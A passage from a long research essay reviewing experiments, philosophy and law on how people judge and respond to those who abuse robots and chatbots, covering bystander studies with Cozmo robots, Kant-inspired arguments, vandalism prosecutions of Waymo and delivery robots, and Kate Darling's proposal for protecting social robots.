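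These experiments compare cruelty with kindness, so they can't isolate the penalty for cruelty. Wieringa and colleagues recommend adding a version in which the man does nothing to the robot. Until someone runs it, the midpoint of the scale, 3, is a rough substitute. Readers rated Dr Richardson almost exactly 3 when he oiled the emotionless robot and half a point below 3 when he stabbed it, so most of the gap between the two ratings is probably a penalty for cruelty. But readers may not rate a man they know nothing about at 3.

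Dr Richardson is also an unusually bad case. He was responsible for George and stabbed it often, out of envy in one experiment and boredom in the other. Envy reflects badly on a person whether or not he acts on it. A passer-by who kicks a robot once reveals much less about himself. His colleagues have years of other evidence about him, whereas readers of the story had only a paragraph about Dr Richardson.

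People seem to draw broad conclusions about someone's character from how that person treats a robot. In *Ethical Asymmetry in Human-Robot Interaction*, Wang, Bartneck and colleagues (2026) had 146 American adults read short stories about people who treated robots well or badly, then rate each person's courage, justice, prudence and temperance. The four ratings were very closely correlated (above 0.9). Someone who was cruel to a robot therefore also seemed less brave, although cruelty doesn't necessarily imply a lack of courage. Wang and colleagues suspect that participants were judging the behaviour as good or bad without distinguishing between the virtues.

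Whether observers think about an abuser's character may depend on how the machine looks and what the person does to it. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, the viewers who wrote about the abusers' character had mostly watched the two robots that people kicked and laughed at. One viewer thought that someone who wants to treat a robot poorly probably wants to treat people poorly too. Others said that sparing a robot that feels nothing is a mark of a good person.

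Observers are more forgiving when the machine provoked the abuse. *The experience of humans' and robots' mutual (im)politeness in enacted service scenarios* (2024) asked 24 people what they thought of someone being rude to a robot that had been rude first. Twenty disapproved, and one explained that people nearby would think "the person is not a nice person in general". But 12 of the 24 also found the rudeness somewhat understandable, for instance because the robot had no feelings or had started it.

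### The same abuse with a human victim

To find out whether abusing a robot seems as bad as abusing a person, researchers need to show the same abuse of both. *The morality of abusing a robot* (Bartneck and Keijsers, 2020) did this without hurting anyone, by using a parody of Boston Dynamics' robot videos made by the special-effects studio Corridor Digital. In the parody, engineers torment a humanoid robot until it turns on them. An actor played the robot, and the studio then replaced him with a computer-generated machine. The studio gave the researchers both versions.

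Each participant watched 16 clips with either the human or the robot as the victim. In 14 of them the engineers abuse the victim, with acts ranging from calling the victim useless to firing a gun, and in the other two the victim fights back. Participants rated each act from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (required). The abusive acts averaged 2.40 when the victim was human and 2.53 when it was a robot, both between "unacceptable" and "frowned upon", and the difference was not significant.

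That doesn't mean the two are equally acceptable. The analysis covered 127 people, and within the margin of error, abuse of the robot could be about a third of a point more acceptable. Bartneck and Keijsers had also excluded 39 people who had seen the footage before or found it unrealistic. With them included, abuse of the robot was rated slightly more acceptable (2.61 versus 2.41), but the difference was still not statistically significant.

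The study's design probably hides a difference, because each participant saw only one kind of victim and never had to compare a man with a robot. A viewer may call shooting a robot unacceptable because it is about the worst thing one can do to a robot, and still think that shooting a man is far worse. If the same people had rated both, the average ratings would surely have differed more. Küster and Swiderska did find a clear difference when they asked about pointing a taser at a human or a robotic face.

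Bartneck and Keijsers think that viewers condemned the abuse because the robot seemed humanlike to them, rather than because bullying is wrong whoever the victim is. They base this on the clips in which the victim fights back. Viewers were more forgiving of the human (3.74) than of the robot (2.99), because the robot's blows seemed more abusive. But this is weak support, because if the robot had seemed like a person, viewers should have granted it the same right to defend itself. The result fits better with the other explanation, that people disapprove of bullies without seeing the robot as a human's equal.

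This would be enough to affect a person's reputation. But the participants rated acts rather than character, so we can't tell from their answers whether they would think equally badly of the two bullies.

### Whether anyone treats the abuser differently

No experiment seems to have tested whether people are less willing to hire, trust or befriend someone who has abused a machine. Yang and colleagues asked viewers whether they would stand next to the robot or tell it a secret, but didn't ask the same about the people who had kicked it.

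Some evidence suggests that how people use AI affects how much others trust them. According to the University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence*, people who use AI to write personal messages seem less caring and less trustworthy, even if they finish the message themselves and are honest about the help. Using AI to write code drew much less criticism. But the people who used AI for messages had let down the recipient, so the result is only weak evidence about how observers judge someone whose only victim is a chatbot. It also doesn't show whether observers act on their opinions.

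Public anger had some effect on Boston Dynamics. In 2015, the company published a video of employees kicking its four-legged robot Spot to show how well it kept its balance, and many viewers called the kicks abusive. The company later added a note to its videos assuring viewers that such treatment doesn't irritate or harm the robot, as Bartneck and Keijsers recount. But adding a disclaimer takes little effort, and a company with customers to please has more reason than most people to care what strangers think.

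The missing experiment, on whether people trust someone less after seeing them abuse a robot, would be easy to run. In 2016, Jillian Jordan and her colleagues measured the value of a good reputation in money. They found that strangers entrusted more money to people who had punished a selfish player at their own expense. Researchers could let participants see a partner either shake a crying robot or sit through a boring task to spare it, then decide how much money to entrust to that partner. Adding a third partner who never met the robot would let researchers separate the penalty for cruelty from the reward for kindness.

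If participants entrusted less money to the partner who shook the robot, the difference would measure R in money. We could learn about the partner's character from this test only if the participants' distrust were justified, and people may well be wrong to distrust someone for shaking a robot.

### Kant's argument and its extension to robots

Philosophers have long defended a similar inference about animals. In his lectures on ethics, Immanuel Kant held that people owe nothing directly to animals, because animals lack reason. In his view, a man who shoots his old dog when it can no longer earn its keep doesn't wrong the dog, but he damages the humanity he needs in his dealings with other people. Kant warned that someone who is cruel to animals is "no less hardened towards men".

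A person who torments a dog may do so because he is already hard-hearted, or tormenting the dog may make him harder. An observer deciding whether to trust him needs only the first claim, but a parent who wants to stop a child from kicking a robot usually has the second in mind.

Kate Darling, who ran the experiment with the mallet, reasoned that if cruelty to animals makes people inhumane, cruelty to social robots that behave like companions may do so too, and that this could justify protecting the robots. Simon Coghlan and his colleagues called the supposed connection a virtue link between social robots and humans. Wieringa and colleagues summarise the link as the idea that cruelty to robots may make people indifferent to cruelty toward living beings.

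Hitting a robot is weaker evidence of bad character than hitting a dog. Someone who keeps hitting a yelping dog has to ignore its pain or enjoy it, but someone who hits a yelping robot may just know that it is playing a recording. Darling's argument works best for robots that people respond to as they would to an animal, because the person then has to suppress the same pity. It works less well for someone who never felt any pity for the machine and had no reason to. Much therefore depends on what the person thought he was doing. A man who kicks a robot because he hopes it hurts has revealed something nasty about himself, even if the robot feels nothing.

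The philosopher Shannon Vallor, quoted in BBC Science Focus' *Robots are already with us*, argues that people who spend most of their free time torturing robots are not living well, because they aren't developing any trait that makes a human life go well. This would hold even if they were perfectly nice to other people. But the argument also gives other people less reason to worry about them, and the same criticism applies to many harmless ways of wasting time.

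### Whether kindness to robots counts as well

Robert Sparrow, another philosopher, argues that viciousness toward robots is real viciousness, but that petting a robot dog isn't really kind. In his view, virtue takes practical wisdom, which includes seeing what a situation calls for. Someone who comforts a machine that can't feel has misjudged the situation, even if he means well. Vice doesn't require practical wisdom, so a foolish person can still be cruel.

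Mark Coeckelbergh replied that vice requires practical wisdom too, because deliberately harming a robot requires knowing where it is vulnerable. This isn't very convincing, since kicking a robot over takes little knowledge. Aristotle, from whom both philosophers take the idea of practical wisdom, also distinguished it from cleverness in getting what one wants, and a skilled torturer has only cleverness.

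Wang and colleagues tested whether ordinary people share Sparrow's intuition and concluded that they don't. They wrote stories about the treatment of a robot at ten levels of moral acceptability and looked at how ratings of virtue changed across the levels. A cubic curve fitted best, and they took this as evidence of symmetry.

The shape of the curve is inconclusive. A cubic curve is symmetrical around its inflection point, where its bend changes direction, but that point doesn't have to be at neutral behaviour. The measure of acceptability, used for one axis, was also poor, because participants' answers to its three questions hardly agreed with one another (a reliability of 0.288, where researchers usually want at least 0.7).

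Across all four virtues, people in the worst stories averaged about 3.1 out of 10 and people in the best about 7.9, each 2.4 points from the middle of the scale. In the second-worst and second-best stories, praise went further from the middle than blame. So the participants praised kindness to robots at least as much as they condemned cruelty. They may still be making the mistake Sparrow has in mind, because his claim is about what virtue is, which a survey can't refute.

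One result does fit Sparrow's view. In the second experiment by Wieringa and colleagues, participants gave the man more credit for oiling a robot that showed emotions than one that didn't, but they judged the stabbing equally bad with either robot. We would expect this if kindness, unlike cruelty, requires a recipient who can feel. However, the difference in credit was small and didn't appear in the first experiment.

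### Whether cruelty to machines carries over to people

Several experiments have found that dealing with an AI changes how people treat each other shortly afterwards. In *How Human is AI?* (2026), people worked with ChatGPT and then wrote an email, without its help, to an imaginary subordinate who had skipped a required test before a product launch. Those who had blamed ChatGPT for poor work wrote more negative emails than those who had encouraged it to feel proud (2.21 versus 1.38 on the researchers' measure). This comes close to testing Kant's causal claim. But the study compared blame with praise, so the gap may have arisen because praise made people gentler, rather than because blame made them harsher. People also wrote the email straight after the chat, so the effect may have been a passing mood.

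People can become harsher toward others after working with an AI, even if they don't abuse it. *People judge others more harshly after talking to bots* (Tey, Mazar and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with 1,261 participants in all. Participants who had done a creative task with an AI later rated another person's work more negatively than those who believed they had worked with a human, even when they thought the other person would never see the rating. They had also been more demanding and less warm toward the AI during the task, which may have influenced their later ratings.

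*Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* (Harrell and Traeger, 2025) also found that dealing with bots affects how people later treat humans, in two experiments with 4,171 participants. The experiments used cooperation games, so they show that habits of cooperation can carry over from bots to people, but cruelty may not carry over in the same way.

Being kind to machines may not stop people from treating each other worse. *AI induced dehumanization*, by Hye-young Kim and a colleague, argues that when machines seem to have rich emotional and social abilities, people see machines and humans as more alike, which can lower their view of humans. LSE's *How friendly AI makes us treat real people worse* adds that they may then treat real people as less deserving of care. If so, someone who considers a chatbot a friend and is never harsh to it could still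 treat a waiter worse. Kant's argument, by contrast, assumes that people will keep their respect for humans as long as they avoid cruelty.

Parents worry most about children who bark orders at voice assistants. Cameron Berg, who runs an AI research institute, told Nautilus that cruelty toward "an intelligent other" might be a very bad social habit, and children are still forming their habits. There is little direct evidence on whether such habits carry over to people. In 2021 Alexis Hiniker and her colleagues taught 22 children aged five to ten a nonsense word, "bungo", that made a slow-talking animated character speed up. When a parent later spoke slowly, most of the children tried the word on the parent, but few tried it on a researcher. Children can evidently carry a way of talking from a machine to a person, but they also notice whom they are talking to. The word was also part of a game,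 so saying it to a parent isn't the kind of rudeness that worries parents. Among adults, a 2019 study by Nathan Burton and James Gaskin found no evidence that people who are impolite to digital assistants are less polite to other people.

Violent video games give us reason to doubt that abusing a machine makes people much more violent. Millions of people shoot simulated humans every evening, and few of them are violent the next day. A 2018 analysis of 24 long-term studies, covering more than 17,000 young people, found that those who played violent games became slightly more physically aggressive over time. A 2019 study of about a thousand British teenagers, with the analysis fixed in advance, found no link. If hours of realistic simulated killing have an effect this hard to detect, an occasional kick at a robot can't be expected to have a large one.

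But games differ from robots in ways that may matter. A player knows that the game is about shooting, and almost never gets the chance to shoot anyone elsewhere. Someone who calls a chatbot a useless idiot could say the same words to his human assistant an hour later. If anything carries over, it is more likely to be rudeness than violence. A review of the research, *Ascribing consciousness to artificial intelligence*, calls the findings on carry-over limited and sometimes indirect, and none of the experiments followed people who regularly abuse machines over time.

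### How much one act reveals

An observer can be right to distrust someone who kicks a robot, even if kicking it didn't make that person any worse. In 1999 Arnold Arluke and his colleagues compared 153 people in Massachusetts who had a record of animal cruelty with 153 of their neighbours. The abusers were about five times as likely to have a record of violent crime. But the cruelty was no more likely to come before their other crimes than after them, so it looks more like a sign of a general tendency to offend than a first step towards other crimes.

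Nobody has done this for robots. The nearest evidence comes from Garcia Goo and colleagues, who found a link between hostile sexism and amusement at an attack on a robot, but their participants only watched the attack.

How much to conclude from a kick depends on how many decent people would also do it. By Bayes' rule, the observer should update like this:

odds that he is cruel, after the kick = odds before × (share of cruel people who would kick ÷ share of others who would kick)

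Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5 percent of people are cruel to others, and that 40 percent of them would kick a robot that was in their way, compared with 10 percent of everyone else. If a woman sees a colleague kick a robot, the odds that he is cruel rise from 5:95 to 20:95, or a probability of about 17 percent. She has reason to be wary, but he is probably not cruel. If she instead hears him swear at a chatbot, which 60 percent of cruel people and 40 percent of others do, the probability rises only from 5 to about 7 percent, which gives her little reason to avoid him.

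Provocation also weakens the inference, because decent people are more likely to lose their temper with a machine that keeps failing. So does payment. If people who think it wrong to kick a robot would do it for $100, as Ouellette says, then we learn little about someone's character from seeing him do it for that sum. Observers don't always allow for provocation or payment. Psychologists have repeatedly found that people attribute behaviour to character even when the situation explains it well, so R may be larger than the abuser deserves.

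### Private chats and approving audiences

Most conversations with chatbots have no audience, so nobody's opinion can restrain the user while he types. The main exceptions are conversations that other people see or hear, as when someone shares a screenshot or a family shares a voice assistant and its owner may be in the next room. Users who want to hide their insults usually can, so the fear of being judged works best as a deterrent in streets and offices, and with robots that people can see.

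An audience that approves of abuse does not deter it. In 2025 "clanker", an insult for robots borrowed from Star Wars, spread through social media, where people competed to make the funniest videos with it. For anyone who wants to impress such an audience, R is negative. In the example from the first section, where the gain was 5 and the expected fine 0.1, suppose that a man's friends are certain to see the kick and will think 10 points better of him for it. His guilt would then have to exceed 14.9 to stop him, compared with 3.9 when a stranger might disapprove. Filming the kick weakens the deterrent further as long as only his friends see the video. If it reaches his employer, R may turn out to be much higher than he expected.

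Groups can also tolerate abuse without finding it funny. Carlson and colleagues describe a hospital where Bilge Mutlu and Jodi Forlizzi observed a delivery robot. Nurses on one ward adjusted their routines to the robot and treated it well. On another ward, nurses treated it with disrespect and locked it away when they could, and their colleagues accepted this. A nurse on that ward had little reason to worry that shutting the robot in a room would hurt her reputation, and letting it out might have annoyed her colleagues more.

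## When bystanders step in and when they join in

A bad reputation harms an abuser later, if at all, but a bystander can act immediately by telling him to stop. In the model this is a small external sanction, where S is only a moment's embarrassment but p can be high if people usually speak up. A bystander can also carry the robot out of reach, which removes B because the abuser can no longer kick it. Or the bystander can laugh and join in the abuse.

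People who ignore a robot's spoken warnings may still stop mistreating it when a person objects. *Too good to be true* (2024) describes a field experiment on free gifts in which 21 people stole cookies from a Nao robot and nine touched it uninvited, most of them pressing its power button repeatedly. The robot told them not to touch it, or not to take a cookie without permission. Two people quickly walked away, but most of the others found the warnings funny and touched the robot more, until the experimenters came over and told them to stop. Nobody stole or grabbed anything when a human was offering the gifts. The experimenters were in charge of the robot, though, so they had more authority than a passer-by who objects.

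### One witness and a toy robot

Tan, Vázquez and colleagues (2018), in *Inducing Bystander Interventions During Robot Abuse with Social Mechanisms*, staged the abuse of a Cozmo, a small toy robot that makes noises and shows emotions. Forty-eight adults each learned Braille letters on a tablet beside a man who pretended to be another participant. The man got answers wrong on purpose and took it out on the robot. He called it a "stupid toy" and later lifted it, pushed its head down, shook it and knocked it over. The experimenter had left the room so that her presence would not influence the participants.

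For half the participants, the robot acted happy about right answers and sad about wrong ones, while for the rest it showed no interest. When the man abused the robot, it either did nothing, looked sad and shut down for 15 seconds, or acted sad and later angry.

Of the 48 participants, 45 set the robot upright after the man knocked it over, 38 of them in front of him, and 16 moved the robot. Twenty-seven discouraged him with a remark, such as asking why he was angry. Nobody told him outright to stop, though one comment came close: "You probably shouldn't do that."

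Participants also said afterwards whether they had intervened. Each person appears twice in the table, once under how the robot reacted to answers and once under how it reacted to abuse.

| Robot's behaviour | Said they had intervened |
|---|---|
| Reacted to answers | 17 of 24 (71%) |
| Showed no interest in answers | 10 of 24 (42%) |
| Shut down after abuse | 10 of 16 (63%) |
| Did nothing after abuse | 9 of 16 (56%) |
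| Acted sad or angry after abuse | 8 of 16 (50%) |

The videos don't support the impression that the robot that reacted to answers got more help. Half the participants with the robot that didn't react to answers moved it, compared with a sixth of those with the robot that did. Tan and colleagues suspect that people felt freer to move a robot that had no part in the task. Participants also disagreed about what counts as intervening. Nine of the 21 who said they had not intervened had made at least one remark against the abuse.

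How the robot responded to the abuse made no significant difference to how many people intervened, although with 16 people per group, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. Participants whose robot shut down rated the verbal mistreatment at 6.63 out of 7, compared with about 5.1 among those whose robot acted sad or angry, and they also reported more distress. An angry robot may look as if it can take care of itself, and in five answers participants cited its annoying noises as a reason for doing something.

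Many participants helped for reasons other than disapproval of the man. Feeling bad for the robot came up in 18 answers, but wanting it to work came up in 14 and wanting to avoid damage in nine. One participant said they had no money for robot repairs. An abuser who sees someone put a toy back on its tracks for such reasons may not feel rebuked.

Bystanders who didn't step in mostly thought the robot was just a toy or that it was not their place to tell a stranger how to treat an object. One feared "being judged for caring about the robot", so that person saw a risk to their reputation in helping the robot rather than in abusing it.

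We also can't tell from this experiment whether objecting works, because the man's script had him escalate whatever anyone said. The best evidence that it might work comes from human bullying. Tan and colleagues cite research in which other children stepped in during 20 to 25 percent of bullying episodes, and separate research in which such interventions stopped more than half of the bullying among primary school pupils. Objecting may be less effective against a man who thinks he is hitting a toy, because he may be harder to shame.

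### When other robots look sad

Two years later, a Yale team that included Marynel Vázquez tested whether other robots could prompt people to help. In *Prompting Prosocial Human Interventions in Response to Robot Mistreatment* (Connolly, Mocz and colleagues, 2020), 30 people built things from blocks with three Cozmo robots and a researcher posing as a participant. A yellow Cozmo kept making mistakes, and the researcher called it stupid, pushed its head down, shook it and threw it across the table. Each time, the yellow robot looked sad and shut down for ten seconds. The other two robots either did nothing or turned toward it and looked sad as well.

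When a robot was being abused, people were more likely to intervene if the other robots looked sad. IEEE Spectrum's *Can Robots Keep Humans from Abusing Other Robots?* lists 13 reasons people gave for not intervening, which give a rough idea of the difference. Nine came from people who saw the other robots do nothing, and four from people who saw them look sad.

Some interventions were much stronger than anything Tan's participants had done. The researchers counted an intervention as strong if someone physically interrupted the abuse, said "Don't do that", or made the abuser question it, for example by asking whether anyone had told them to shake the robot. They counted checking on the robot afterwards or telling it "It's OK yellow" as weak. According to the Yale Daily News, some participants changed how the group did the task so that the robot would not provoke more abuse. This protects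 the robot without confronting anyone, but also spares the abuser embarrassment.

The sad robots did not make people report more empathy for the yellow one or see its treatment as worse, although Connolly and colleagues had expected more empathy. One explanation they have since offered is that the idle robots discouraged people from stepping in, because their lack of reaction made doing nothing seem normal. People can have this effect on each other. In 1968 Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke seep into a room where people were filling in questionnaires. Three quarters of those who were alone reported it, but only one in ten did when two others, who were in on the experiment, ignored it.

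The study had no group with only the yellow robot, so we can't tell whether the sad robots encouraged people to step in or the idle ones discouraged them. The abuser also remarked that the other robots "looked sad for him", which drew attention to the harm and might have been enough to prompt people to step in, even without the robots' sad faces.

### Who is upset by an attack

*Understanding the situation of bystanders to inform anti-bullying interventions* describes an analysis of 35 studies in which more empathic bystanders were more likely to defend a human victim. So it would help to know who is most upset by an attack on a robot.

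Garcia Goo and colleagues used four versions of a video in which a man called Carlos slams a victim against a table, then suffocates the victim with a plastic bag and finally with a rope. The victim, called Alejandro or Alejandra, is a man, a woman, or a Nao robot with masculine or feminine cues.

Viewers felt more distress when the victim was female, and the victim's gender made a bigger difference than whether the victim was human or a robot. Distress differed by 0.49 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the answers varied) between female and male victims, compared with 0.23 between human and robot victims. The effect of gender did not differ significantly between humans and robots. Sympathy differed more between human and robot victims than between female and male victims.

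The effect of gender probably comes from a social script. Perceived mind can't explain it, because viewers credited male and female victims with almost the same capacity to feel. Viewers who scored high on benevolent sexism, the belief that women are delicate and need men's protection, were more upset in general. The attackers were also all men, and a man strangling someone called Alejandra looks like domestic violence. Versions with a female attacker would show how much of the distress came from that resemblance.

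Men reported less distress than women and nonbinary viewers. Only men found the attack on the robot funnier than the attack on a person, though on average they did not find the videos funny. Viewers who had been psychologically abused in the past year tended to be more distressed, but the correlation was weak, at about 0.15.

Giving delivery robots women's names might bring them more sympathy without getting them more help. Nobody in this experiment had a chance to intervene, and distress is a poor guide to what people do. Tan's participants were more distressed when the robot shut down but were not clearly more likely to help it. At Yale, people helped the yellow robot more when the other robots expressed sadness, though they didn't report more empathy. A feminine persona also seems to attract sexual harassment, as the chatbot studies suggest, so the names might increase abuse as well as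 sympathy.

### How abuse spreads

Seeing someone kick a robot and get away with it can change almost every term in the model for the next person. A fine seems less likely, nobody nearby seems to disapprove, and the kick may look like fun. Kicking robots may also start to seem normal, which lowers M. During a trial run of the Yale experiment, the yellow robot wrecked a structure that a participant had helped build. After seeing the researcher abuse the robot, that participant mildly mistreated a robot too. The researchers then made the yellow robot's mistakes less serious. Tan and colleagues note that children in the Japanese mall also abused the robot partly because others were doing it.

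Taeshik Gong, a marketing professor at Hanyang University in South Korea, used videos of customers mistreating a service robot to study how bystanders respond. Times Higher Education's *Revealing Psychological Pathways Shaping Behavior of Customer Witnessing Robot Mistreatment* (2026) describes two responses. One is behavioural contagion, in which other customers come to see the rudeness as normal and may copy it. The other is empathy, in which they feel concern for the robot and are more inclined to help.

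Whether bystanders empathise with a mistreated robot or copy the hostility depends partly on the robot. According to Robotics and Automation News (2025), people are more likely to empathise and less likely to imitate if the robot has expressive eyes, an emotional voice or gestures that suggest a personality, while a purely mechanical robot leads some people to copy the hostility. The response also depends on the observer's moral identity, which is how much being a good person matters to their self-image. People who care a lot about this are presumably less willing to join in, because doing so would damage their self-image.

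Gong published the research in the *Journal of Retailing and Consumer Services* in 2025. The Times Higher Education account is sponsored and gives no sample or effect sizes, so it is hard to know how much weight to put on either pathway. Participants also watched a video and answered questions, so their answers may not show how they would treat a robot in front of them.

Customers who see another customer mistreat a human employee seem to side with the employee. In three experiments reported in *When Fellow Customers Behave Badly* (Hershcovis and Bhatnagar, 2017), witnesses were more supportive of the employee, left larger tips and felt more inclined to retaliate against the rude customer. *Can Robots Be Bullied?* (Sanoubari, Young and colleagues, 2021) found that most people described the bullying of both robots and humans as wrong, but were less willing to intervene for a robot.

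The classic evidence for contagion also involves an object. In 1965 Albert Bandura showed children a film of an adult beating an inflatable doll. Children who saw the adult punished copied fewer of the attacks than children who saw the adult rewarded or saw no consequences. But when Bandura offered rewards for imitation, the difference disappeared, so the children who saw the punishment had learned the attacks but held back from copying them. An inflatable doll is made for hitting, unlike a delivery robot, and children may copy more readily than adults. Still, the children who saw no consequences copied about as much as those who saw a reward, so a bystander who says nothing may do more harm than he thinks.

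Bystanders' objections could matter most when they come early. In 1978, the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed why with a model of riots in which people differ in how many others must act before they do. Suppose ten teenagers surround a robot. The first will kick it unprompted, the second will kick it once one person has, the third once two have, and so on. All ten end up kicking it. But if the second teenager needs to see two people kick it instead of one, only the first does, even though the two groups are almost identical. Real people don't have such exact thresholds, but an objection after the first kick might be enough to deter the next person from joining in.

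### What makes someone step in

*An Intuitive Model of Bystander Responses to Workplace Mistreatment* describes one account of helping, in which bystanders must interpret what they see as discrimination, feel responsible and think of something to do before they act. When the victim is a robot, they can easily get stuck at the first step. A visible response from the victim helps them past it, as the shutdown did in Tan's experiment.

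People feel more responsible when nobody else is around to act. Tan's participants were each the only witness, and even so, one wrote that they had not intervened because they felt that someone else would be watching. There seems to be no experiment that varies the number of human witnesses to robot abuse. But fewer witnesses are not always better for the victim. If each of n witnesses independently steps in with probability a, the chance that at least one does is

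1 − (1 − a)ⁿ

More witnesses can make help more likely even when each one is less likely to step in. If a lone witness would step in half the time, and each of five witnesses would independently do so only 15 percent of the time, the chance that at least one of the five helps is about 56 percent. Richard Philpot and colleagues found in 2020 that at least one bystander intervened in about nine out of ten public conflicts caught on security cameras, and that intervention was more likely when more people were present. Those conflicts were between people, though, and a kick at a robot is easier to dismiss.

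A clear norm makes it easier for bystanders to object, because they can appeal to a rule instead of admitting that they pity a machine. Gong recommends signs, recorded reminders and scripted responses from staff. But a sign with a complaint that customers kick the robot every day could lead to more kicking. At a national park in Arizona, Robert Cialdini and colleagues found that visitors stole nearly 8 percent of marked pieces of petrified wood when signs carried a complaint about how many people took it, but less than 2 percent when signs carried only a request not to take it.

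Risk also affects whether bystanders step in. *An Exploration of Victim Blaming and Bystander Intervention*, a review of research on sexual images shared without consent, lists fear for one's safety and worry about an audience among the factors. Tan's participants faced an irritable student with a toy, and he was no threat to them. Someone who sees three drunk men tip over a delivery robot at midnight has better reasons not to intervene, so the high rates of helping in Tan's experiment probably don't apply to situations like that.

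A private chat has no bystanders to step in or join in. Videos of robot abuse have many viewers, but they see the abuse only after it has happened, and each can leave it to thousands of others to object. The person who posts the video may have cut out how the robot reacted. Viewers can see how many people liked the video but not how many scrolled on in disgust, so the abuse seems more widely accepted than it is. Of the obstacles to stepping in, only the physical risk is low online, and anyone who defends a robot in the comments may be mocked.

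When people mistreat a chatbot in public, others online can intervene in time, but they can also copy the abuse. In 2016 Twitter users goaded Microsoft's chatbot Tay into posting racist messages, and everyone could see which tricks had worked. Some users must have disapproved, but the abuse ended because Microsoft took Tay offline within a day.

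## The law on damaging robots and abusing machines

A court can jail someone for kicking a delivery robot only because the robot belongs to somebody else. The offence is damage to property, which different countries call vandalism, criminal damage or mischief, and the victim is the owner. The charge is the same whether or not the robot whimpers when kicked. Owners can normally destroy their own robots without breaking the law.

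### Damage to someone else's property

In California, where many of the recent attacks took place, the penalty for vandalism, which means maliciously damaging or defacing someone else's property, depends on the cost of the damage. For damage under $400, a court can impose up to a year in county jail and a $1,000 fine, according to Davis Vanguard's *Court-Imposed Fines and Restitution Fees Highlight Financial Burden of Mandatory Penalties* (2026). For damage of $400 or more, prosecutors can charge a felony, which may bring two to three years in state prison. Judges can reduce the felony charge, as one did in the case that Davis Vanguard's *Judge Reduces Felony Vandalism, Prioritizes Treatment Despite Prosecution Objection* (2026) describes. The cases in these two articles didn't involve robots, but the same rules apply to robots.

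Two identical kicks to a robot can be different crimes if one cracks a $50 panel and the other a $600 sensor. Someone who tips a robot over without breaking anything may not have committed vandalism.

Police can sometimes use another charge. In October 2026, Carolyn Marvin, a 78-year-old retired professor, stood in front of an Uber Eats robot in Philadelphia until a crowd gathered, then refused to move when officers told her to. They cited her for disorderly conduct, according to Hindustan Times' *Retired college professor, 78, arrested for blocking delivery robot in Philadelphia*. Marvin said she had been "under the impression that I had more rights than the robot did". A 2020 Pennsylvania law classes delivery robots as pedestrians for traffic purposes, so drivers must yield to them at crossings, but it doesn't address cruelty to robots.

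No general law prohibits insulting a chatbot. Harassment and threats are offences against people, and a chatbot isn't a person. A user can commit a crime using a chatbot, for instance by having it write threats to a neighbour, but the victim is then the neighbour. The company that runs the chatbot may forbid insults in its terms of use, in which case a user who insults it breaches a contract.

### Attacks and prosecutions

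According to Popular Science, somebody tore the head and arms off hitchBOT, a hitchhiking robot, in Philadelphia after it had travelled about 300 miles across the United States in two weeks. Its Canadian makers said they had no interest in pressing charges, and nobody was prosecuted. Because the offence was against the makers, hardly anyone else had a reason to pursue it.

In March 2023 a man rammed a security company's patrol robot with a luggage trolley at Jewel Changi Airport in Singapore and knocked it over. Malay Mail's *Jail for Singapore man who rammed trolley into Certis Cisco robot* (2023) reports that the damage came to S$13,080 and kept the robot off patrol for 48 days. The company had named the robot Peter, but the man pleaded guilty to mischief, a charge he could also have faced for ramming a ticket machine. Mischief carries up to two years in jail, and he received four weeks.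 He had been having a schizophrenic episode, and prosecutors said they would otherwise have asked for two to three months and might have sought compensation.

Attacks on driverless cars have led to several arrests and charges. In August 2025, San Francisco prosecutors charged a 45-year-old man with three counts of vandalism causing more than $400 in damage and one count causing less. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Man Charged in Connection with Multiple Vandalism Incidents of Waymo Vehicles* (2025), he allegedly put a traffic cone on one car's sensors, damaged two others, and stamped in the windscreen of a fourth with a passenger inside. Prosecutors also alleged that he was already on release in other felony cases, one involving damage to a Waymo.

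After a crowd vandalised a Waymo in San Francisco's Chinatown in February 2024 and it burned, prosecutors filed charges against a 14-year-old (KTVU's *Waymo vandalism in San Francisco Chinatown pinned on teen, charges forthcoming*). In July 2026 Los Angeles police arrested a man on suspicion of vandalism after a video showed him on the roof of a Waymo, pulling pieces off its sensor (Los Angeles Times' *Shirtless man arrested after police say he climbed, vandalized a Waymo* (2026)). Neither report gives a criminal sentence, so they provide little evidence of how such attacks are ultimately punished. Both cases also involve expensive cars on busy streets, where the repair bill and the danger to traffic make police action more likely than for a toppled food robot.

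### Darling's proposal

Kate Darling, who ran the experiment with the mallet, has suggested a law that would restrict owners too. *Extending Legal Protection to Social Robots* (Darling, 2012) explores limited protection for robotic companions, modelled on animal-abuse laws. It would forbid treating them in ways that would count as cruelty to an animal. The law would cover robots that have a body and are designed to engage people emotionally, such as robotic pets, but not factory arms or text-only chatbots.

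Her main argument does not need robots to feel anything. Robohub's *Giving rights to robots with Kate Darling* (2013) quotes the premise on which it depends, that society wants to protect animals because of people's attachment to them, regardless of what the animals are capable of. The argument then runs as follows:

1. People become attached to animals and suffer when they see them hurt.
2. Society protects animals at least partly for that reason.
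3. People become attached to social robots in a similar way.
4. Society therefore has a similar reason to protect social robots.

Darling found some support for the third step in a workshop where she asked people to destroy toy robots. Smithsonian Magazine's *Should Robots Have Rights?* describes much anxious hesitation before one man reluctantly struck a toy with a hatchet, after which the room fell silent. Watching this kind of destruction can upset people even if the toy feels nothing.

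Another argument for protecting robots by law concerns children. In a passage that Gizmodo's *Should we extend legal rights to social robots?* quotes, Darling writes that a small child could easily equate kicking a lifelike robot with kicking a cat. Parents can stop this at home, but a general law might be needed to stop older children from "torturing" a robot in the playground in front of a toddler who loves a similar one. She also draws on Kant's argument about cruelty to animals.

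Darling is more cautious than the phrase "robot rights" suggests. *Silicon Rights* (barnoldlaw, 2012) reproduces her discussion of two views of what law is for. If laws should reflect what most people want, a widespread wish to protect robots would be reason enough to protect them. If laws should improve how people behave, the drawbacks also matter. Protection would interfere with owners' property rights and cost money to enforce, and companies might exploit customers' attachment to their robots. She also concedes that protecting robots might lead people to stop caring about the difference between real and fake.

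*The Kant-Inspired Indirect Argument for Non-Sentient Robot Rights* (Flattery) defends Kant's argument as a reason to protect even robots that feel nothing. But Tobias Flattery adds that anyone who accepts this argument also has a reason to avoid building such robots. Manufacturers could prevent a good deal of robot cruelty by making their products less lifelike, for example by selling vacuum cleaners without faces.

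### How the law came to protect animals

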